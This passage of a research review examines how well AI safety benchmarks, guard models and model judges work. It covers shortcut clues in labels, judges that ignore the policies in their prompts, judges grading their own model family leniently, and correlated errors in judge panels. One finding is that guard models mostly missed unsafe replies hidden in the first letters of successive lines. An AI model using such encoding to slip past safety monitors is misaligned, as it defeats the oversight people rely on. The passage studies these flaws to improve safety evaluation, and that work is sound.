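Other benchmarks had clues to the labels in their design. One part of MOSSBench contained only safe items and another only unsafe ones, so knowing which part an item came from was enough to label it. In HoliSafe, both items of a pair share an image, and only the request differs. Barrios and Barrios measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random unsafe item a higher risk score than a random safe one. One model reached 0.914 from the request alone and 0.874 when it also saw the image. HoliSafe can still test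 whether a model notices a dangerous request, but its score is weak evidence of visual understanding. A fourth benchmark, VSCBench, showed no such clue.

The audit found no sign that the commercial models used image size. None of the models was clearly less accurate on the 212 MSSBench items where the size rule fails. Barrios and Barrios also released 88 pairs with matching image sizes. The size rule's accuracy fell to 50% on these pairs, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%.

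The risk is greater if the student's developer collected its training data in the same way as the test data. Such a student could score well by learning the clue, even if every label were correct. Text data could have the same weakness if a generator writes safe and unsafe prompts in recognisably different styles, although this audit covered only benchmarks with images.

A model may also label risks correctly without reflecting them in its answers to users. When asked to rate scenes, the small model Qwen3.5-2B gave the more dangerous scene the higher risk score in 92% of 150 pairs. When it answered the same requests as a chatbot, with no safety instruction, it mentioned a risk for 55% of unsafe scenes and 45% of safe ones.

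### Unlisted harms and broad categories

A taxonomy can also miss part of a harm it lists. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model built on synthetic data, a broad category tends to produce a few typical examples, while narrow subcategories force the generator to cover more of the harm.

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to build prompts from a more detailed taxonomy. A language model drafted its top two levels, and experts reviewed them. The team then trained a model on 2,576 expert-written examples to add a third level of specific terms. Another model searched for published research on each topic and noted which countries and groups of people it concerned. The final prompts combined the terms with these details.

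The team gave the prompts to four unnamed language models and used another model to grade the replies. For medical advice, a reply failed if it answered without a disclaimer. For self-harm, a reply failed if the grader rated it harmful or risky. The table shows the average failure rate across the four models.

| Source of the prompts | Medical advice | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human-written datasets | 23.6% | 7.9% |
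| A model with a general instruction | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| NodeSyn, two levels | 24.9% | 13.8% |
| NodeSyn, three levels | 29.8% | 16.5% |

The model-written prompts generated without the detailed taxonomy would have made the models look much safer, especially on medical advice. The paper reports that NodeSyn found up to five times as many self-harm failures as human-written prompts, but that figure comes from one model. On average, it found about twice as many.

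A higher failure rate doesn't by itself mean better coverage. The third level may have made the prompts more subtle without adding any new kind of harm. The human-written self-harm prompts came from a dataset for detecting suicidal thoughts in forum posts, so they may have asked for different things. The grader was also a single model, and reviewers found 60 errors in 700 of its ratings. The researchers recommend repeating the work with a grader from another model family.

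NodeSyn also contains an example of an unlisted harm. The team left medical advice out when it checked the replies with three guard models, because none of them had a category that matched the team's definition of it. That was reasonable, but a developer who reported only the guard models' results would have no score for the domain in which the four models failed most often.

When the guard models graded the self-harm replies, they flagged between 0.6% and 4.2% of the exchanges from the three-level prompts, far below the grader's 16.5%. Rashid and colleagues call this a critical deficiency in the guard models. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. The grader could mark a reply risky for discussing self-harm without offering sources of help, such as a helpline number. The rule given to one guard model covered content that harms people, such as instructions for suicide, and could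 allow the same reply.

### Categories with different limits

Sometimes labelling errors come from the definition of a category. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that models from four architectural families, ranging in size by two orders of magnitude, all failed on the harmful advice category. They usually marked such items safe or assigned them to the category for the underlying illegal act. The paper attributes the failures to the category, which extends a public standard's narrower definition of specialised advice. Since such different models made the same mistakes, replacing the judge would probably not have helped.

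A model can also detect a danger but use a different cut-off for labelling it unsafe. On MSSBench chat, Qwen3.5-2B rated the unsafe scene as riskier in 88.0% of pairs but labelled only 69.8% of individual scenes correctly. Barrios and Barrios calculated that the best single cut-off would raise accuracy on individual scenes to 79.0%. Some of the remaining gap is expected, because comparing two scenes is easier than labelling one.

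Alloula and colleagues tested whether writing the policy into the judge's prompt solves this problem, using ten general models and three safety-specific ones. Their main dataset had 779 human-written prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. People had recorded each prompt's topic and severity separately, so the team could work out the correct label under any new policy without asking them again.

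The original policy covered five topics, including self-harm, sexual content, and violence and hate, and mostly allowed neutral information about them. The team then wrote two altered versions. Policy A classified everything about self-harm as safe and everything about sex as unsafe. Policy B classified any mention of the five topics as unsafe, even a question about where to find help. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but on average they changed about 5%. Some of those changes were in the wrong direction, so the judges may have made less than a third of the required changes.

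Removing the original policy from the prompt changed the judges' accuracy by no more than about two points. This alone could mean that the judges took the policy into account but their own standards already matched it. The results for policies A and B show that the judges often applied their own standards when a policy conflicted with them.

Most judges could follow an unusual rule. When the team defined only ball sports as unsafe, most scored above 95% on a set of harmless sports and educational texts, though two of the safety-specific judges, Llama Guard and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model, did significantly worse. On real safety prompts, all of which counted as safe under the ball-sports policy, the Claude models and one small Cohere model still got between 15% and 45% of items wrong.

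Alloula's team then removed the word "safety" from the task and asked judges to sort the same items into category 1 or category 2, with the same definitions. Judges changed their verdicts under the new policies more than twice as often as before. The effect on accuracy was less consistent. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on safe items and on unsafe items, measured against the correct labels for each policy.

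| Policy and material | "Safe" or "unsafe" | "1" or "2" |
|---|---|---|
| Original, prompts alone | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A, prompts alone | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| B, prompts alone | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Original, prompts with replies | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| A, prompts with replies | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| B, prompts with replies | 68.4% | 49.4% |

The neutral wording greatly improved results with policy A on prompts alone but made them much worse with policy B when replies were included. A developer who tries it should therefore check whether the changed verdicts are correct, not just count them. GPT-5.2 was among the judges that followed a new policy most readily, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was among those that did so least readily, but judges that followed policies more readily were not reliably more accurate.

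Giving the judges new facts worked somewhat better than changing their rules. On 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06. The explanations gave no consistent benefit on the multilingual prompts, probably because the judges could already interpret most of the terms. The English result shows that a judge can use the definition of a new word for a known harm, but not that it will apply a new category of harm.

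### Relabelling a benchmark under another policy

In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks up written policies before judging a reply. One model argues that the reply breaks the policy, another defends it, and a third gives the verdict. When the system disagreed with the human labels in existing benchmarks, the team examined some of the cases and concluded that the labels were wrong.

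Two examples come from JailJudge, a benchmark for judging replies to jailbreaks. In one, a model explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. In the other, a model offered to write a fake news article intended to cause panic. JailJudge labelled both replies safe, but Suleymanov's team changed the labels to unsafe, citing the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks.

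Many people would agree with both corrections, but the corrections could mean either that JailJudge's annotators misapplied their own rules or that MLCommons has stricter ones. Only the first is a labelling error. To tell which happened, someone would have to relabel the items using JailJudge's original instructions.

The correction is not independent of CourtGuard. The team used the MLCommons policy to decide that CourtGuard was right, but CourtGuard already had that policy in its document store, in a five-page version that the team had condensed from 53 pages. Like the recheck of WildGuard's test labels, the audit covered only disagreements, so it missed any shared errors. A more independent check would have people who had seen neither verdict apply each policy in turn to a mix of disputed and undisputed items.

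In one of the team's own tests, three people labelled replies to nine kinds of attack, and the same policy also defined the correct labels. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard did very well, which the paper says was expected because its prompt followed the MLCommons taxonomy. That explanation applies equally to CourtGuard, which scored about the same.

CourtGuard's measured accuracy depended on which policies it was given. Running on GPT-OSS-20B, it matched 84.0% of JailJudge's labels with only the MLCommons policy and 88.7% with OpenAI's policy as well. But the team had rejected some of those labels for conflicting with the MLCommons policy, so a developer needs to decide which policy the labels should follow before treating a higher match as an improvement.

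Suleymanov and colleagues also replaced the safety policies with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism. CourtGuard classified 90 of 100 edits correctly, and the underlying model got 86 right without it. Like the ball-sports policy, Wikipedia's rules probably conflict little with what a model has learned about safety, so this result doesn't show that a judge will follow a safety policy that contradicts its training.

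### Using a second taxonomy

A second taxonomy, written by people who haven't worked from the first, can help separate these failures. Suppose a developer has taxonomies A and B, prompts written from each, and people who grade every reply under both sets of rules. If the same reply gets different verdicts under the two sets of rules, the policies differ on what they allow. If a student model does worse on B's prompts than on A's under the same rules, it may have learned the wording of A's prompts, or B's prompts may be harder. Categories that appear only in B may be harms that A missed.

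Using model judges instead of people for this comparison is risky, because a judge that largely ignores the definitions in its prompt will give similar verdicts under A and B, making the two policies seem to agree. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that accepts a new or altered policy at run time, which makes such tests easy to run. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) proposes a stricter test for image safety, in which developers train a model on one policy and test it on policies it hasn't seen. In either case, the developer should include items whose correct label changes between policies, because a judge that follows only its own standards can do well on the other items.

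Two taxonomies can also overlap for the wrong reason. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. The same formula applied to two lists of 14 and 17 harms with 13 in common, the numbers in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, gives

14 × 17 ÷ 13 ≈ 18.3 harms in total.

Together the lists contain 18 harms, so they would seem almost complete under the formula, which assumes that they were compiled independently. If both were based on the same company policies, they would overlap heavily however many harms were missing from both.

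A developer looking for harms that neither taxonomy lists needs material collected without using either one, such as incident reports, user complaints or a random sample of real conversations. The people reading it would also need permission to record problems that fit no category. Rashid's team did part of this by searching published research, but it searched for topics already in its taxonomy.

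## Safety judges and safety labels checked against people

Human labels are the most direct check on a safety judge, because people's mistakes don't come from the judge's training data. Most of the evidence comes from audits of safety data that compared existing judges with people or with each other. One controlled experiment changed superficial features of the replies. None of the studies varied how closely a student's training data were related to its judge.

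### Agreement beyond chance

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited seven guard models on Chinese safety data. Four language models each answered 9,415 risky prompts, most of them disguised versions of 538 originals. The team labelled the 37,660 replies safe, unsafe or disputed under an internal policy.

People supplied only some of the labels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 labelled every reply first. If all three agreed, their label stood, and three safety experts checked a random 20% of these cases without seeing the models' labels. Otherwise, Claude Opus 4.8 decided the label, and the experts checked 40% of the cases where two models had agreed and 80% of those where all three differed. An expert decision always replaced the model label. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another. Yang's team acknowledges that the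 final labels may contain errors that the labelling models share.

About 20% of the replies to disguised prompts were unsafe according to this key, so a guard model that labeled every reply safe would match about 80% of the labels. WildGuard matched 82% but flagged only 23% of the unsafe replies.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement between two raters that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

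Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept its own rate of "unsafe" verdicts but assigned them at random. The key marks 20% of replies unsafe and WildGuard marks about 7%. At random, the two would agree on "unsafe" for 0.20 × 0.07 = 1.4% of replies and on "safe" for 0.80 × 0.93 = 74.4%, so chance agreement is 75.8%. WildGuard's kappa is therefore (82.1 − 75.8) / (100 − 75.8) = 0.26. A guard model that labeled every reply safe would have a kappa of 0.

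The paper doesn't report kappas, but the published error rates are enough to calculate them. Qwen3Guard's "disputed" verdicts count as safe here.

| Guard model | Matches the key | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| NeMo Guard | 81% | 26% | 6% | 0.25 |
| WildGuard | 82% | 23% | 3% | 0.26 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82% | 43% | 8% | 0.39 |
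| MD-Judge | 83% | 47% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3Guard | 84% | 45% | 7% | 0.43 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83% | 64% | 12% | 0.49 |
| PolyGuard | 34% | 43% | 69% | −0.14 |

The first six guard models are within three points of one another on raw agreement, but the best kappa is almost twice the worst. Kappa doesn't show which kind of error a model makes more often. Five of the seven models had more misses (unsafe replies judged safe) than false alarms (safe replies flagged as unsafe). YuFeng-XGuard had slightly more false alarms than misses, and PolyGuard had far more.

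When a reply hid its message in the first letters of successive lines, none of the seven guard models caught more than 26% of the unsafe cases. The models come from several developers, so this weakness isn't limited to one developer's models.

Other recorded misses depend on the policy, which counts a faithful translation of harmful text as unsafe. In one example, a model translated a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures and dismissed talk of its dangers. The translation is "unsafe" in the key, but YuFeng-XGuard labeled it "safe". Someone who thinks a translator isn't responsible for the text would agree with the "safe" label.

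### Labelling only the flagged replies

Safety judges look much worse in the audit with the most human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that four open models gave to 100 harmful requests. Labels ran from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. Labellers judged whether the reply tried to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 replies itself, and workers hired through a labelling service labelled the rest after passing a short quiz. When the team rechecked 90 assignments, it agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

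The team then tested four safety judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. On average, the judges were right slightly more than half the time (the paper gives both 53% and 57%). A different cut-off wouldn't have helped much. For one judge on Llama 3.1 8B's replies, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on how the team had elicited the replies, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

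These figures cover only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled only those. That excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, and a judge is right about all 900 plain refusals but only 55 of the 100 flagged replies. The judge's overall accuracy is 95.5%. A developer could truthfully report very high agreement with people for a judge that is close to guessing on the hard cases. Flagged replies also make up the reported failure rate, so the judge's accuracy on them matters more for a safety claim than its overall accuracy.

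Schwinn's team found that judges tended to flag too many replies. Of the replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, the team reports that people labelled 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, but the paper swaps the two percentages. The counts are probably right, since the team also says that labels became rarer as severity rose. If so, people confirmed only 22% of the flagged replies. Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT hadn't flagged, so we can't tell how many harmful ones it missed. Yang's team did include unflagged replies and found that most errors were misses. The difference in sampling may partly explain why the two audits found opposite kinds of error.

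The four judges also shared errors. When the other three were all wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%, whereas independent errors would have left it near its usual level. At least two of the four descend from Meta's Llama models, but the team didn't test whether ancestry mattered. As with the résumé ratings, mistakes in the human labels could also explain some of the pattern.

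On some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels. When the team kept only the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, average accuracy rose to 70%. Some of that gain was guaranteed because the team selected requests by judge accuracy. A benchmark limited to those requests would leave out the cases that judges handle worst.

### Two judges without human labels

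Comparing two judges is cheaper than hiring people, but it can't show which judge is right. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small language models and compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 405B as judges for 16 of them. It used no human labels. The judges marked each reply harmful, safe or ambiguous, and "ambiguous" included nonsense and irrelevant text. The table shows their verdicts on 6,400 replies to HarmBench requests.

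| | Llama: harmful | Llama: ambiguous | Llama: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: harmful | 234 | 196 | 2 |
| GPT-4o: ambiguous | 502 | 2,594 | 437 |
| GPT-4o: safe | 261 | 233 | 1,941 |

The judges agreed on 75% of replies, with a weighted kappa of 0.56, which treats a disagreement between "harmful" and "safe" as worse than one involving "ambiguous". But Llama labeled 997 replies harmful and GPT-4o only 432, so replacing GPT-4o with Llama would raise the measured failure rate from 6.8% to 15.6%. The judges agreed on only 234 of the 1,195 replies that at least one of them labeled harmful.

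On Simple Safety Tests, a set of short, plainly unsafe requests, agreement rose to 81% and weighted kappa to 0.70. Direct contradictions also rose, from 4% of replies to 11%. Only GPT-4o judged the reply harmful in 92 of these cases, and only Llama did in 85. Because such disagreements can nearly cancel out, two judges can report similar failure rates while disagreeing about which replies failed.

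The rankings also depended on how ambiguous replies were counted. Shaik's team recalculated the HarmBench ranking with those replies counted as safe, as harmful or at values in between, and with them left out. With GPT-4o as the judge, a model's best and worst ranks differed by an average of 7.4 places.

### Apologies and other superficial features

A judge can agree with people for the wrong reason. For example, safe replies often begin with an apology, so a judge that only looked for apologies would often be right. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (*Safer or Luckier?*, 2025) tested for this in eleven judges from five model families, all released by 2024.

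The researchers asked people and AI judges which reply was safer in each of 2,303 pairs of replies to 576 prompts. Three trained annotators labelled most kinds of pair, and their majority vote set the label. Two specialists labelled each of the pairs about child sexual abuse, which made up half the total, and agreed 97% of the time. The judges matched the human labels on 62% to 71% of all pairs. No single judge matched them on more than 59% of the 108 self-harm pairs.

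These figures are percentages without a kappa, and differences in the instructions probably lowered them. Judges had to call a tie if two replies were equally safe, while people were encouraged to choose the higher-quality reply, so a judge that followed its instructions perfectly could still disagree with people.

To measure the effect of an apology, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apologetic refusal to the start of a reply, left the rest unchanged, and asked judges to compare the two versions, which should have tied. In a second test, they added the apology to all of one model's replies and measured how much its win rate against another model changed.

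| Judge | Agreement with people | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in win rate from apologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 points | +6 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 points | +15 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | +67 points | +10 points |
| Command R | 62% | −49 points | −8 points |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 points | +1 point |

Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often, but an apology influenced it strongly. Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement with people and almost ignored the apology. Choosing a judge by its agreement with people therefore wouldn't have avoided the apology's influence.

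The direction of the error varied between judges. Most judges rated an apologetic reply as safer, which could hide harm, while Command R rated it as less safe. A fake citation usually made a reply look less safe, and extra length made little difference when the meaning stayed the same. The order of the two replies had the largest effect on win rates, changing Claude 3 Haiku's win rate by 29 points.

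Apologies are a particular risk with students trained on model-written refusals. A student might learn to apologise and then give the harmful answer anyway, and many of these judges would rate that response as safer because of the apology.

### Self-preference in safety grading

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of self-preference among these audits. The benchmark has 500 prompts about risks to children. Language models wrote the prompts, some in the voice of adults who want help gaining a child's trust and others in the voice of children who treat a chatbot as a partner or therapist. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (seriously harmful). The final score weights Opus at 70%, GPT at 25% and Gemini at 5%, and a reply fails at 1.7 or above. The team chose the weights and cut-off that best matched human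 judgments.

Claude Fable 5 failed on 2.3% of prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 on 7.0% and GPT-5.4 on 58.0%. Since a Claude model supplied most of the grade, the Claude models' low failure rates could reflect self-preference.

The team first looked at each judge separately, checking whether it gave its own family a lower failure rate than other families, and found no strong pattern of self-preference. Awuni and colleagues advise against this row-wise comparison, which could easily miss self-preference. GPT-5.4, for example, failed so often that it could have graded itself leniently and still given itself the highest failure rate.

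A second analysis did find the effect. The team fitted a regression to 7,489 verdicts by single judges, adjusting for each judge's strictness and each answering model's overall failure rate. Judges were less likely to reject replies from their own family (coefficient −0.350, *p* = 2 × 10⁻⁹). The coefficient multiplies the odds of rejection by *e*^−0.35, or about 0.70. If a judge from another family had a 30% chance of rejecting a reply, a judge from the same family would have about a 23% chance.

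Krishna-Kumar and colleagues call this same-family leniency, but the regression covered five answering models, and the only same-family pairs were the three judges grading their own replies. The regression therefore measures self-preference and doesn't show how Opus graded Fable 5. With only three such pairs, one very lenient judge could account for most of the result. A judge may also pass its own bad replies because it repeats the misjudgment that produced them, as with GPT-5's failing code.

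The effect is too small to explain the ranking. If Opus had the average leniency toward itself, correcting for it would raise its failure rate from 7.0% to a little under 10%. The best non-Claude model, GPT-5.5, failed on 21.7% of prompts. Opus also kept a low failure rate when the team left it off the panel.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as mental health counsellors. GPT-4o mini played the client, revised the client's approach if the counsellor behaved safely, and judged the conversation for harm. One of the counsellors, GPT-3.5 Turbo, came from the same developer as GPT-4o mini. The final rate of harmful conversations was 94.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and between 91.4% and 99.7% across all eight models. These rates don't suggest that GPT-4o mini was lenient towards GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the study's design makes leniency hard to detect.

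But the process stopped only when the judge found harm or after five revisions. Suppose a strict judge has a 60% chance of flagging each attempt and a lenient one has a 50% chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one flag in six attempts (the original and five revisions) is 99.6% for the strict judge and 98.4% for the lenient one, so repetition reduces the ten-point gap between the judges to about one point.

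The results before any revision are more informative because they are further from 100%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 60.3%, the third lowest of the eight. It may have been a safer counsellor than most at that stage, or the judge may have been lenient. Having a second, unrelated judge grade the same conversations could help show which. But detecting a small bias would take many more conversations if the two judges often disagreed for other reasons.

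None of these studies varied the family of the generator, labeller and judge on the same safety items. *CAREBench* comes closest. Three judges from different families graded the same replies from several models, but the study didn't train student models or vary who wrote the prompts.

A full experiment could use three model families. Each would generate a training set, and each would label all three sets, giving nine labelled sets and a student trained on each. A judge from each family would then grade every student on the same prompts, for 27 grades. People would also label the students' replies, so researchers could see how far each grade was from the human one and whether the gap depended on the generator, the labeller or both.

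A smaller check could use existing data. Yang and colleagues published every guard model's verdict on every reply, along with the name of the model that wrote the reply. Researchers could use these data to test whether Qwen3Guard is more lenient toward Qwen3.5 than the other guard models are. They would need to treat the reference labels with care, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro helped label replies from DeepSeek-V3.2, a related model.

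### When people disagree about safety

Human labels can be uncertain even when nobody makes a mistake. For most of *CAREBench*, parents judged replies by their own standards, without a formal policy. One parent may want a chatbot to refuse any conversation about self-harm, while another may want it to keep a distressed child talking. When a second parent relabelled the replies to 30 prompts, the two agreed 78.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.525. Parents also compared pairs of replies, and in 17.5% of 120 repeated comparisons they chose opposite winners.

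The three-judge panel matched the human labels 79.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. Parents matched each other about as well, but similar agreement doesn't make the panel as good as a parent. The panel's figure may also be slightly too high, because the team chose the panel's weights and cut-off using the same labels.

How often a judge could match a single parent depends on how parents' disagreement is spread across replies. If parents split 87 to 13 on every reply, two random parents would agree about 78% of the time, and a judge that always gave the majority view would match a single parent 87% of the time. If instead parents were unanimous on 56% of replies and evenly split on the rest, two random parents would again agree 78% of the time, but no judge could match a single parent more often than that. The panel's 79.6% could therefore be close to the best possible result or well short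 of it.

The kind of disagreement also matters. Individual parents differ partly at random, but leniency toward one model is a systematic error. A lenient judge could have the same kappa with people as two people have with each other and still score that model too highly.

Experts can differ too. In *MHSafeEval*, annotators agreed least on three types of harm, all of which involved a counsellor who went along with a client's harmful idea without proposing it. In one example, a client prefers herbal supplements to prescribed antidepressants, and the counsellor replies that some people do prefer that. The benchmark rates this as 4 out of 5 for severity. Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues take the low agreement as a sign that even trained clinicians can overlook such harms. It could also mean that clinicians disagree about when to correct a client and when to keep listening.

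Missing context can also cause disagreement. For *CASE-Bench*, Sun and colleagues (2025) paired each of 450 harmful-looking requests with one context in which answering would be safe and one in which it wouldn't. About 21 people labelled each of the 900 items, and the majority view became the label. Without the context, labellers would have to assume who was asking and why in order to choose a single correct label.

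A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. A judge gets the same credit for matching an 11-to-10 decision as for matching a unanimous one, and the same penalty for siding with the ten as for disagreeing with everyone. Developers who keep the vote counts can report results for clear and contested items separately.

An extra label such as "disputed" may not capture these differences. Yang's team used it for 465 of its 37,660 replies. At least 365 of those came from prompts that involved encoded text, so the label may have mostly marked replies that were hard to read.

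Model labellers can make a contested item look settled. If people would split 60 to 40 on a reply but three related models all call it unsafe, the training data will show a unanimous label.

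## Panels of judges from different developers

A common remedy for a biased judge is to add judges from other developers and let them vote. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed such panels as a cheaper and less biased replacement for a single large judge. How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Researchers have measured this in controlled comparisons, mostly on general tasks and once on comments that people had labelled for toxicity. AI developers have also described using each other's models and tests in their own evaluations, but they didn't design those evaluations to measure shared error.

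### When a majority vote helps

Suppose three judges each label 1,000 replies safe or unsafe, each gets 200 wrong, and the majority decides. The panel mislabels a reply only when at least two judges do, so its accuracy depends on how their mistakes overlap.

| Overlap between the judges' mistakes | Replies the panel gets wrong | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No two judges err on the same reply | 0 | 100% |
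| The judges err independently | 104 | 89.6% |
| All three err on the same replies | 200 | 80% |
| Exactly two judges err whenever any do | 300 | 70% |

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Without independence, a panel may be no more accurate than its members, or even less accurate.

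Verga's panel had three small models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They checked whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. On one question set, the panel's agreement with human annotators (kappa) was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4 and 0.749 for Haiku, its best member. On another, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. GPT-4's low score was partly due to its prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725.

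The panel cost about an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo, and its scores for different models were closer to the human scores than any single judge's were. On one set of harder questions, each model received its highest score when it judged itself. Having several judges vote limits the effect of this, as it did in Pombal and colleagues' committee. But every judge in these tests could see a correct answer, which leaves less room for shared mistakes than there is when models judge safety without an answer key.

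### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the correct answer.

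All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. Independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on about 0.04 pairs, or one pair in every 25 tests of this size. The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them. On the other 29, they all chose the same wrong label. On the remaining 22 of the 51 pairs, they split between the two wrong labels. If the only labels had been "safe" and "unsafe", all 51 mistakes would have been unanimous.

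Kohli summarised the overlap as a number of "effective votes". Let *k* be the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors. If the errors all vary equally, averaging *k* judges multiplies the variance of a single judge's error by [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*. Averaging *n* independent judges would multiply it by 1/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

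The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel supplied 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 effective votes. A tenth judge with the same correlation would raise this to 10 / 4.52 = 2.21. The total can't exceed 1/*r*, which is about 2.6, however many such judges are added.

| Judges | Effective votes, *r* = 0.391 | Effective votes, *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
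| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 2.21 | 3.57 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 4.81 |

Three judges with a correlation of 0.2 would supply almost as many effective votes as nine with a correlation of 0.391.

The formula describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote, which Kohli measured directly. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. On two similar tasks and a test of preferences between chatbot replies, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

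Voting can still help a developer who lacks the human labels needed to find out which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first task, so a developer who picked one at random would expect to do 4.5 points worse than the panel.

Some pairs are hard for everyone, which would make even unrelated judges err together. To measure this effect, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains only a small part of the overlap. The shuffle doesn't account for any pairs that are easy for people but hard for language models.

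### Different developers, similar mistakes

Choosing judges from different developers barely reduced the error correlation in Kohli's panel. The correlation was 0.44 for the two OpenAI models and also for the two Meta models, while pairs from different developers averaged 0.39. The three pairs with the highest correlations each combined models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60.

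Kohli also tried a panel with only the best judge from each developer. It supplied 1.93 effective votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.44. The strongest judges apparently tend to misjudge the same pairs, so picking the top model from each developer may produce a less varied panel than picking less selectively. Asking the judges to reason step by step also raised the correlation, from 0.39 to 0.46.

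Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave the same three sentence tasks to a larger and newer panel of 32 models from ten developers, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The panel supplied between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine judges did.

The team also had a panel of 32 judges label 1,000 online comments as toxic or not, which is the closest of these tasks to safety labelling. At least 50 people had rated each comment. The panel was equivalent to just 1.68 effective votes, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.58. The team had sampled equally from comments that few, some and most people called toxic, so contested comments were probably more common than in ordinary traffic.

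If a panel of 32 judges splits 20 to 12 over whether a comment is toxic, that is weak evidence that people would split in the same way. Li, Yu and Li compared the share of judges who called each comment toxic with the share of people who did. By squared error, the 32 judges matched the human shares about as well as 1.5 randomly chosen people would.

Choosing the members more carefully helped a little. The team started with the five or seven judges that were most accurate individually, then searched for the best panel that replaced at most two of them. This raised accuracy in every case, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. On the toxic comments, the five-judge panel improved from 68.5% to 69.9%. The replacements ranked 11th or lower individually, so they helped by making different mistakes. The team chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

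### Changing the voting rule

More elaborate voting has recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and also tried a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's error pattern. Neither closed more than 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

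A developer can also accept an output only if every judge approves it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests this rule on database code. Applied to safety, the rule would pass a reply only if every judge called it safe. Compared with a majority vote, it would let fewer unsafe replies through and reject more safe ones. As with consensus filtering, mistakes that all the judges share would remain. Kohli's judges were wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts.

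Voting also cannot correct a bias that the whole panel shares. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to score diagnoses that ten other models had made from patient records. The three judges agreed so closely that taking the median score had no clear advantage over taking the mean, but their combined scores were consistently stricter than medical experts' scores.

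### Measuring how alike two models are

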